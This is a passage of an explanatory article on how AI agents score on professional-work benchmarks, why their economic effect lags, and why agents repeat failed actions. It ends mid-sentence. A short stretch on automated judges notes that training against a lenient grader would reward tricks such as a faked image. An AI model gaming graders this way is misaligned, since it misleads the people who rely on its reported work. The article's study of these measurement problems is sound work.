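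The difference between a preference and a threshold also doesn't explain the gap in the way one might expect. Suppose a client accepts any work worth at least 6 out of 10. If a professional's work is worth 8, a model that always produces work worth 7 loses every comparison, but the client always accepts its work. If the professional has a bad day and produces a 4, a model's 5 wins, although the client would accept neither. Judging by the experts' ratings of its losses, GPT-5 would have scored about 82% on GDPval if its work only had to be acceptable. The Remote Labor Index is stricter than an acceptance test because a model's work must also match how well the professional's work satisfied the brief.

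Disagreement among graders explains some of the gap. Two GDPval graders agree 71% of the time, about the rate expected if each picked the wrong winner in 18% of comparisons. A model whose work was better on only 10% of tasks would then score 0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.18, or about 24%. Graders must agree more often when the difference in quality is large, because a uniform 18% error rate would make any score below 18% impossible, and GPT-4o scored 12.5%. Still, errors on close comparisons push GDPval scores towards 50%.

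Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index agree 94.4% of the time, so chance adds little to its low scores. But this figure overstates how reliable the evaluators are, because nearly every project fails and two people who rejected everything would agree 100% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

Nobody has had GDPval's graders judge the freelance projects, or the freelance projects' graders judge GDPval's tasks, so the number of points each difference accounts for is unknown.

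### What both tests leave out

In both tests the model gets one complete request and delivers one result. It doesn't have to find out what needs doing, ask the client a question or revise the work after comments. GDPval also excludes tasks that need proprietary software, personal data or much unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, team projects and anything else that involves dealing with people.

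Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and tested part of it. They still supplied the right files but cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where in the files to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it had trouble working out the context.

*APEX-Agents*, a third test in Brand and Burnham's comparison, includes some of the mess of real work. Its banking, consulting and law tasks come with folders full of duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' documents. The tasks take a professional only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The irrelevant files may partly explain the low score, but the test's developers had also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

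Leaving out revision may affect models and people differently, because a freelancer's final files may include changes the client asked for, while the agent gets no client feedback. In the July update, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that reviews each result as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The center says this improves results, although the second agent's requests may not match what the client would want.

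### Objections to the scores

Brand and Burnham's main criticism of the first Remote Labor Index results was that the agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The index's developers replied that they had since installed more software and greatly extended the time limit, and that Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only about 4% of projects. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when a project required one.

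These changes address the objection but make the trend harder to interpret. The rise from 4.17% to 15.8% reflects newer models as well as better equipment and the critic agent, and the July update does not include a score for an older model in the new set-up. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two new models. The center says Fable 5 costs more per token and needed the larger budget to finish most projects.

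Another problem is that the professional's work passes by definition. The evaluators know which files are the professional's, and nobody has measured how often they would accept the work of a second, equally good freelancer. If the rate were 68%, as it was for the human-written changes in METR's code study, the same correction would raise Fable 5's rate from 15.8% to about 23%. But the evaluators spend an average of only 11 minutes on a project, so they may miss faults that a paying client would find.

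Brand and Burnham worry that GDPval's graders may judge superficial qualities instead of thinking like a customer. Claude Opus 4.1 did well with good layout even though it made more mistakes in following instructions than GPT-5, which fits this worry, although a client may reasonably care about layout. Formatting does affect the score. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully and turn each page into an image to look for faults. This removed black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by about 5 points.

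Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the public GDPval tasks require a forecast for a period that is now over, such as an energy market forecast for the first half of 2025. A model with web access can look up what happened.

Human judges are expensive, but neither test has a good automated replacement for them. OpenAI's automated grader agrees with experts 66% of the time. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens the files in real applications, and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. It ranked the models almost correctly, so it can help track which model is ahead, but its pass rates are far too high.

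### Long tasks with checkable results

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* avoids this problem by using professional tasks that a program can grade. The current version has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry. They include laying out a circuit board and finding out why a payment system is failing. In one legal task, the agent has to calculate the fees owed from a billing register and a jurisdiction's rules, and a program compares its answer with a hidden reference total.

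In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 45.9% of the tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi 3.1 Pro (both 43.4%) and GPT-6 Astra (42.6%). Gemini averaged 77.4% with partial credit. An employer who needs fully correct work would care about the completion rate, though someone who plans to correct the work might care more about the partial-credit average.

These scores don't show that models can do almost half of such jobs, because the selection favours work that a program can check, and models learn such work most easily by RL. A program can check a fee calculation, for example, but not whether a lawyer's advice was sensible. Scores also depend heavily on the software the model runs in. In *MBABench 2.0*, another test on Snorkel's site, agents build financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of the tasks when run in OpenAI's coding program Codex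 and 7.9% when run in ChatGPT.

Artificial Analysis tests longer work with AA-Briefcase, in which a model works through a simulated multi-week project with many linked tasks and thousands of files. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, enough for a judge to prefer its work about 63% of the time. Its analysis was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it presented its results less well.

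Astra improved on multi-week projects but did worse on the GDPval tasks. Artificial Analysis noticed that it took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for its predecessor and 60 for Fable 5.1. It may have stopped polishing its work earlier, in which case the lower score reflects how much effort OpenAI trained it to put in rather than a loss of skill.

### What a rising score shows about transfer

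A higher score on these tests is good news for someone who wants to use a model for professional work, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from transfer. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional environments but doesn't say which ones, so some may closely resemble the tasks in these tests.

The tests differ in how easily a developer could train on near copies of them. Agents' Last Exam is the easiest to imitate, because its 122 public tasks come with programs that could serve directly as graders in RL. Its organizers plan to replace public tasks about every six months and keep others private, which protects the answers, but developers could still train on tasks in the same format. GDPval's public tasks also show what kind of work to expect, and a developer could hire people from the same 44 occupations to write similar tasks, with rubrics that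 a model could use for grading.

Similar freelance projects would be cheap to collect, since Mazeika and colleagues paid $41 on average, but models' work on them would be hard to grade. If a developer used the Center for AI Safety's automated judge for RL, people would have rejected about 65% of the GPT-5.5 results that it passed, even if it passed everything that people accepted. Training would then reward tricks like the fake bathroom picture. This grading problem makes the rise to 15.8% somewhat better evidence of transfer than a similar rise on a test with a ready-made grader. But a company may have a better judge of its own, and it could train models to imitate professionals' files without any grader.

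A model's score can also rise a lot without the model gaining much professional skill. In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, for example, most of the GDPval gain came from avoiding complete failures. The model may mainly have picked up habits such as finishing the task and delivering the right file, which it only has to learn once.

The size of an improvement can depend on who measures it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6%, a gain of about 6 points. In Snorkel's results, the gain is about 12 points when only fully completed tasks count and 25 with partial credit. OpenAI and Snorkel probably used different versions or settings.

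Results across many tasks are more informative than a rising score on one benchmark. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate models' results on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, collecting over 60,000 evaluations. They found gradual improvement across many tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. The gains should have been patchier if developers had only trained towards a handful of benchmarks. This pattern could come from general improvement or from training on a very wide range of office tasks.

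## Weak transfer or slow adoption as the reason for limited economic effect

Models have become much better at professional tasks, but their economic effect is still modest outside a few occupations. In July, Rinehart (2026) wrote in *The AI Revolution Is Running Ahead of the Workplace* that AI was making a difference in narrow categories of work but hadn't yet transformed the wider economy. The five main explanations are that models may generalize poorly, simulated practice may differ too much from real work, models may be unable to learn on the job, firms may be slow to adopt them, and people may be unable to check the output fast enough. Several could be true at once, but each leads to a prediction that the others don't.

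### What each explanation predicts

If models generalize poorly, as Sutskever thinks, small changes to a familiar task should cause failures that a person with the same practice would avoid. This should happen even when the simulation is accurate and a program checks the result immediately. Surge's *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* attributes poor generalization partly to simplified training environments, where a model may learn shortcuts that don't work elsewhere.

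Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, borrows the robotics concept of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how well a skill works in simulation and in reality. The robotics company Figure trained a virtual robot to walk, and the real robot could then walk without any adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because, unlike a floor that stays still, the hammer moves, and the simulation has to reproduce all the forces between tool and hand. A small inaccuracy can teach the robot a technique that fails in reality.

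Lee compares programming to walking because both can be simulated accurately. The rules of a programming language determine exactly what a program does, so code that works in a training environment should work elsewhere. The same is largely true of mathematical proofs written in Lean. Most other office work involves people and the wider world, which nobody can simulate well, so Lee doesn't expect massive disruption of other professions in 2027 or 2028. If he is right, AI's effect on an occupation should depend on how accurately developers can simulate the work, and a sales team that reorganized itself around AI would still gain little.

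Code may be less different from other office work than Lee suggests. Python's rules determine what a program does but not whether a maintainer wants it, as METR's code study showed. Language models were also trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, while Figure's robot had no comparable preparation for using hammers. Some models got better at simulated customer service after training in synthetic environments that contained no customers, although language models played the customers in the benchmark.

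In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel argues that models have had limited economic effect because they lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at jobs like tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and they didn't improve with feedback as his human editors had. He compared training them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. A model can learn his preferences during a session, but it loses most of them afterwards. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code would often reverse an improvement he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

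In a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replied that each lab prepares its slides differently and building a separate training process for every such task isn't worthwhile. He accepted that it makes sense to train models once on common tools like web browsers. But he took the labs' spending on environments for office software as a sign that they don't expect models to pick up such skills on the job. He quoted Beren Millidge, who thought the effort put into expert-written training material showed that models still lacked a core ability to learn. By September 2026, as described earlier, Millidge no longer expected a lasting gap between simulation and reality.

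If Patel is right, a model could match a new employee on the first day but fall behind over the following months, even with access to every company document. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the first essay, argued that the obstacle on most useful tasks was different. Agents at the time couldn't match a person given three hours on a programming task, and he thought this was mainly because they were bad at acting as agents or got confused. He also thought RL could work much like human learning once models needed fewer examples and got better at judging their own work. Patel has since become more optimistic about AI and expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still says that missing learning abilities make models less productive.

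Others emphasize adoption. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that jobs will have to adapt a lot. If adoption is the main limit, the economic effect should keep growing for years even if models stop improving, and firms using the same model should get very different results depending on how they organize their work.

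Patel calls this explanation "cope". He cites the researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into firms immediately, and argues that a model as capable as a person should be even easier to take on because it could read all the company's files in minutes. This is a strong argument that firms would not ignore a digital worker as good as a human one. It is weaker for existing models, because firms know how to supervise a new employee and who is responsible for that person's mistakes, but are still working this out for agents.

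Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests that slow adoption isn't the whole explanation, because their employees have early access to the models and strong reasons to use them. As mentioned earlier, the tasks that models can complete there are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest. Naam adds that from June to October 2026, the length of task that models could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than those trends predicted.

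The last explanation is that checking has become the bottleneck. If so, people should produce many more drafts, programs and ideas, but finished work should grow more slowly and unchecked work should pile up. A more capable model would add to the pile unless its work also needed less checking.

### How mistakes add up over a long job

Test scores can overstate an agent's practical usefulness even if its skills transfer perfectly, because longer jobs give it more chances to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 10-step job with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, but a 100-step job with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It would score very well on a test of short tasks but still be unreliable for an employer with long jobs.

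The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. If it notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes before they cause harm, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − 0.01 × (1 − c))ⁿ:

| Share of mistakes repaired | 10-step job | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| Half | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

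An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes is about as reliable over 100 steps as it would be over 10 steps if it repaired none. Making an agent better at noticing its mistakes can therefore help as much as making it more accurate.

Mistakes also tend to cluster, since an agent may misunderstand the request in one attempt and get many steps wrong, then get none wrong in the next. In an extreme case, it gets every step right in 99% of attempts and every step wrong in the rest. Its accuracy per step is 99%, and it also completes 99% of jobs, however long they are. For both reasons, multiplying the accuracy of single steps can make an agent look much worse at long jobs than it is. The calculation is too optimistic if accuracy falls as a job goes on or if repairs cause new mistakes.

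A person can instead check the original agent's work after every 10 steps and send back any part that contains a mistake. The agent then needs about 11 attempts at these 10-step parts to complete the 100-step job (10 ÷ 0.904), and the person checks each attempt. The finished job is correct if the person notices every mistake.

### How companies use agents

Many companies limit their agents to short stretches of work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Among deployed agents, 68% take ten steps or fewer before a person steps in, and 47% take fewer than five. These figures come from 60 respondents, out of the 86 who described agents in production or pilot use, though people often cite the 68% as a finding about all 306. If the 60 were a random sample, the true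 share could be anywhere from about 56% to 79%.

Reliability was the main difficulty. When asked for their top priority, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. In the interviews, Pan and colleagues found that incorrect results became more common as tasks got more complex. Teams often responded by limiting what agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a workflow fixed in advance by people. The only agent allowed to explore freely worked in an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests.

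One team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatments. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order. If it makes a mistake, the team may find out only when a patient's approval is late or someone loses money. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare exception, because compilers and tests quickly reveal many mistakes. An agent that gets such feedback is much more likely to fix its own mistakes, as in the lower rows of the table above.

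The survey also found signs of slow adoption. Agents had to work with older systems and existing security rules, which limited what some could do. A new model could break a workflow that depended on the old model's behavior, so some teams kept older models running alongside new ones. For similar reasons, teams rarely trained models themselves. Fourteen of the 20 used models as supplied, and only one used a model trained with RL for its purpose.

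These agents were still useful. Practitioners said agents that took minutes to respond were about ten times faster than people. But the survey covers only teams that chose to build agents and were willing to talk about them, so it can't show why other firms haven't adopted any. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and current models may need less supervision.

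### Trials with experienced developers

Slow adoption can't explain the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial, because the participants already had AI tools. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers believed AI was speeding them up. The trial ran from February to June 2025, before much of the progress in coding agents.

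METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they chose not to submit some tasks. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

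One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. A few such omissions can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each, on which AI saves 5%, and two tasks that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 42, saving 47.5%. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

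METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives an idea of how large the understatement might be. It estimates a speed-up of 20% under assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6%. However, reanalysing the data cannot show the speed-up on tasks that developers never submitted.

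The 2025 trial had a similar weakness. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving tasks out of the study because they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as leaving out large, open-ended ones. So the 19% slowdown may not have applied to all of the developers' work even then.

Time per task is also becoming a poor measure of productivity. Some developers work on something else while an agent runs, or take on different tasks because they have an agent. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked people how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more value they produced, but warned that respondents find such questions hard to answer accurately (METR, 2026).

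These developers' reluctance to work without AI is good evidence that adoption was no longer the main obstacle for them. It is weaker evidence that AI made them much more productive, because the developers in the first trial also liked the tools. METR's fixed research task, described earlier, is better evidence of progress since that trial.

### Scientists and the cost of checking

Scientists have also adopted AI widely, and their experience offers the clearest evidence for a bottleneck in checking. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but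 not lab experiments*). About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

Reading and correcting AI output takes up only part of the time saved. Among scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it on checking. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five. The larger obstacle is often testing the ideas in the real world. Codreanu, interviewed in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), said that researchers in computational fields can test an idea entirely on a computer. In physical fields, researchers may have to run the experiment to check a prediction.

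In a 2024 example given by Google DeepMind, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Without access to their unpublished result, the AI agent Co-Scientist suggested five explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first. This would have saved the team years. But Penadés recognized the correct explanation because his team had already done the experiments. Another lab with the same five suggestions would still have had to test them.

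The survey has weaknesses. Hall notes that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be very wrong. Codreanu and colleagues also didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, so a growing backlog may contain many that aren't worth testing.

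Two AI companies have published data on how scientists use their models. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Scientists used Claude most for work it already did well rather than for the problems they found hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists followed up on the model's output after about a third of requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

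These scientists already use AI but avoid it for the hardest problems, which suggests that its abilities limit how they use it. However, the work that models do well may also be the easiest to check, and usage data can't show whether ability or ease of checking matters more to the scientists.

### Software compared with other occupations

In software, slow adoption now looks like the weakest explanation. Many developers don't want to work without AI, and models have improved quickly at tasks with automated tests. Their training evidently carries over to a good deal of real programming, as Lee's argument predicts. The main limits seem to be code quality and the work of checking it, since someone still has to find the faults the tests miss. Lee points out that even in software, the mass unemployment many people expected hasn't happened. Even with faster coding, people still have to decide what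 to build and take responsibility for it.

In other occupations, the evidence favours both limited model ability and expensive checking as reasons. The test on freelance projects gives the model each job directly, so a firm's reluctance to use AI can't lower the score, yet the best published result is only 15.8%. In Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed agents, reliability was a bigger concern than compliance or governance. For experimental scientists, the time and cost of experiments would remain a serious limit even if models reasoned without mistakes.

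Slow adoption probably matters too, but it's hard to separate from the other causes. A hospital may require a clinician to approve every tenth step because its agent makes too many mistakes, which can make the hospital look like a slow adopter. If a better model made fewer mistakes, the hospital might still take years to change its rules. Slow adoption would then be the main limit, even though the rules were a response to unreliability.

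The success of AI in software doesn't show which of the other explanations is right either. Code is easy to simulate and check, pre-training text contains a lot of it, and AI companies have concentrated much of their RL on it. Each of these could explain why software is ahead. Outside software, poor generalization and inaccurate simulation would both make a model do worse at work than in training, and outsiders can't compare its performance in the two settings because they don't know which tasks the leading models were trained on. Patel's explanation remains the least tested, because none of these studies followed an agent and a new employee through the same job for several months.

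## Agents that repeat failed actions

In the earlier calculation for long jobs, agents got credit for every mistake they notice and repair, but sometimes they repeat a failed action exactly. A retry can be sensible, for instance when a server was briefly down, so researchers have to decide which repetitions count as a fault. They use quite different definitions, which produce different rates.

### Three ways to count a loop

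The *International Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) counts an attempt as repetitive if the agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments at least three turns in a row. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as looping if the agent made the same call at any earlier point in the attempt and gets back an identical observation.

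*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing trajectories, uses the state of the environment instead. A cycle is a series of actions that brings the environment back to an earlier state, and a single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A loop is a cycle that repeats the one just before it:

loop ratio = actions in repeated cycles ÷ all actions

Suppose an agent starts in the hall of a simulated house and has to find a letter:

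| Step | Action | Observation | Looping action (DeLoop) | In a repeated cycle (TIDE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to study | A desk with a drawer | – | – |
| 2 | Open drawer | It is locked | – | – |
| 3 | Open drawer | It is locked | yes | yes |
| 4 | Go to hall | An empty hall | – | – |
| 5 | Go to study | A desk with a drawer | yes | – |
| 6 | Go to hall | An empty hall | yes | yes |
| 7 | Go to study | A desk with a drawer | yes | yes |
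| 8 | Take key from under desk | You have a key | – | – |
| 9 | Unlock drawer | It is unlocked | – | – |
| 10 | Open drawer | A letter | – | – |

The testing exercise wouldn't count this attempt, because no call occurs three times in a row. Chen and colleagues would count it and identify four looping actions. Step 10 isn't one of them because the drawer opens this time, although the agent has made that call twice before. In TIDE, step 3 repeats the cycle of step 2, and steps 6 and 7 repeat the round trip of steps 4 and 5, so the loop ratio is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. None of the three measures takes into account that the agent succeeds.

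*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) uses a language model to judge whether an agent repeated steps without justification. This method can leave sensible retries out of the count, but the count then depends on the model's judgment.

### How often agents repeat themselves

In the testing exercise, government AI institutes from several countries gave two openly released models hacking tasks in which they had to find a hidden string. Model E made three identical calls in a row in 28.9% of its attempts, and Model F did so in 12.4%. In one transcript, the agent wrote that it was giving up because the system wasn't responding, then wrote the same thing on the next turn.

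Model E repeated itself more than Model F but also solved more of the easier set of exercises (67.5% compared with 56.5%). Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts, and Model E in less than 10%. An agent that quits early has little opportunity to loop, so a low repetition rate isn't always a good sign.

In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) had models travel from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, with at most 30 steps. They counted any return to an earlier page as a loop, even a reasonable retreat from a dead end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the 200 easy tasks and still solved 62% of the tasks in which it looped. It solved 95% of the easy tasks overall, so all ten of its failures must have involved loops.

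Gemini 3 Pro looped in 86% of the hard tasks, where the shortest route takes seven or eight links. It solved only 10% of those but all the others. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of the hard tasks. Ziomek and colleagues report its success rate in those as both 1% and 12%, but only 12% is compatible with its overall success rate of 18%. In a sample of both models' reasoning, they found mentions of the repetition in nearly every attempt with a loop. In many attempts, the model still went back and forth between neighbouring pages until it ran out of steps.

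TIDE measured 17 models in five simple environments. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a loop ratio of 32.0% in FrozenLake, a small grid game, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had ratios close to zero in all five environments. Larger models generally looped less than smaller ones in the same family. The high rates in Wikipedia races show that strong models can still get stuck on harder tasks, although some of the difference comes from the looser definition.

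The way an agent plans also affects how often it repeats itself. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering tests when it chose one step at a time. When it planned the whole task in advance, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%.

### Whether repetition causes failure

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) tested Jev, a fast and inexpensive model that picks from a list of allowed actions without writing out its reasoning. In 64 of 100 map-reading tasks in a text game, Jev repeated itself, meaning it took the same action in the same observed state at least three times. It solved only 3 of those 64 tasks, but all 36 of the others.

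Repetition may be more common in failed attempts without causing the failures, because a difficult task could cause both. Failed attempts also tend to last longer, which leaves more time for repetition. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of harmlessly repeating an action at each step. If it solves a task in 15 steps, the chance of at least one repetition is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. If it fails and continues to a limit of 100 steps, the chance is about 63%.

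A better test of whether repetition causes failure is to prevent it. Yu and colleagues replaced each of Jev's repeated choices with its highest-rated action that wasn't yet a repeat. Repetitions fell from 5,462 to 42, and Jev solved 62 map tasks instead of 39. Repetition therefore seems to have caused some of the original 61 failures, but 38 tasks still failed with almost no repetition. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, occasionally took over instead, 97 tasks succeeded despite 282 repetitions. Most of the 38 failures evidently came from Jev not knowing what to do next.

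Blocking helped Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, even less in CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves with tool calls. When the agent repeated a call, Chen and colleagues returned the earlier result instead of running the call again. The success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.3%, and in about 71% of tasks the agent still proposed a call it had already made. Jev has to choose from a list, so blocking one action forces it to try another, whereas Qwen3-8B could keep issuing the blocked call.

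### What makes an agent repeat itself

One proposed cause is that a failed action often leaves the environment unchanged. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model had to open a mechanical puzzle by moving its joints in the right order. When a joint didn't move, the model saw the same puzzle again and got no new hint about what to try next. Conditions with more loops had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.69), which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

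Another explanation is self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely because they remain in its context, the text it reads before acting. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this for single tool calls in six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For a call that was bound to fail, it compared how likely each model was to write the call before the attempt and after the call and its error message had entered the context. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failing one rose from 6% to 54%.

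To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't mention success or failure. This splits the effect in two:

change in log-probability = effect of the call's text + effect of the error message

For the smallest model, the total increase was 23.92, of which 21.69 came from having the failed call in the context, where the model could copy it. The error message should have reduced the increase but instead added the other 2.23, perhaps because it named the tool again. In a second test, on repairing programs, error messages did reduce repetition, but by far too little to offset the copying.

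How often the models would repeat a failed call varied widely. If they always chose the most likely next token, they would repeat the call word for word in 19% of cases on average. That average comes almost entirely from the three SmolLM2 models, which would repeat it in 27% to 43% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% for the other three models. Within each family that Gumaan could compare, the larger model was less affected, so these results may not generalize well to the models people use at work.

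Chen and colleagues' result with Qwen3-8B seems to be the opposite of Gumaan's, though the two are compatible. They copied CodeGym attempts at 300 points and removed the record of the agent's latest call from half of the copies. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The results differ because Gumaan made up the failing calls by altering correct ones, and the models were already unlikely to write them. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had just chosen itself. Without the record, it was back in the same situation and often made the same choice.

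Gumaan also found that when agents acted freely, deleting a failed attempt from the context made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. Instructing agents not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong worked better, and removed 76% of the increase in log-probability. For Qwen3-8B, the wording mattered less. At points where it had looped before, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 16.5% to 18.9% with three reworded versions, and 43.3% with no record.

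Summaries are a likely cause of loops. Agents on long tasks often have to summarize their history to make room in the context, and a summary can leave out what the agent has tried. With its full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of CodeGym tasks. The rate rose to 57.3% when it summarized everything beyond 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate nearly tripled with summaries.

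Better summaries alone don't solve the problem, since agents still looped in 62.7% of tasks when their summaries explicitly listed past actions. In about a quarter of attempts with ordinary summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context.

Some endless loops are caused by the agent's software rather than the model's judgment. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 faults in agent software that lacked a firm limit on repetition. One program kept asking the model for a plan until it got a reply it could read, with no limit on the number of attempts.

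### Whether RL makes loops more or less common

GRPO should discourage loops if they are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones at the same task. With summaries, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of attempts with a loop and 68% of those without. If 57% of attempts contain a loop, loops appear in about 63% of failures and 39% of successes. However, if loops are more common in failures only because hard tasks cause both loops and failures, training on success wouldn't reduce them.

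Chen and colleagues didn't test GRPO with task success as the reward, because they expected one score per attempt to teach the model too little. They did test several other rewards on Qwen3-8B:

| Reward in GRPO | Tasks with a loop | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Matching a known correct action | 52.7% | 25.0% |
| Partial credit for a near match, with more varied attempts | 32.7% | 27.3% |
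| One loop-based reward per attempt | 47.3% | 25.3% |
| Penalty for every looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% |

Loops became less common in every case, even when the reward had no term for them. The reward for exact matches had little effect because GRPO learns only from groups whose attempts have different scores, and only 2.7% of groups met that condition. These results don't support the idea that RL inherently makes agents more repetitive, which Sutskever's remark about single-minded models might suggest. But they come from one model and unusual rewards. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier project, RAGEN, in which multi-turn RL could trap agents in repetitive reasoning.

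TIDE includes three pairs of models in which one version has extra training to reason at length. That version had a lower loop ratio in 8 of 15 comparisons and a higher one in 7. Qwen3-4B's ratio fell from 36.7% to 4.5% in WebShop, while Phi-4's rose from 2.6% to 35.7%. The versions differ in more than RL, so these comparisons can't isolate its effect, but they show that more reasoning doesn't reliably prevent loops.

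### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues' training method, DeLoop, needs no grader for the task. In one CodeGym task, the agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, gets the position (3, 0), and repeats the search twice with the same result because it hasn't marked that server as visited. It later marks the server, which ends the loop.

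The method turns such episodes into training examples in four steps:

1. The agent attempts training tasks while summarizing its history.
2. A program flags every call that repeats an earlier call and gets the same observation.
3. For each flagged call, the program finds the first later action in the same attempt that is a different call and not itself a loop. In the example, this is marking the server. If there is no such action, the program discards the case.
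4. Training teaches the model to prefer the later action to the repeated one, given the history just before the repetition.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For each pair, it minimizes

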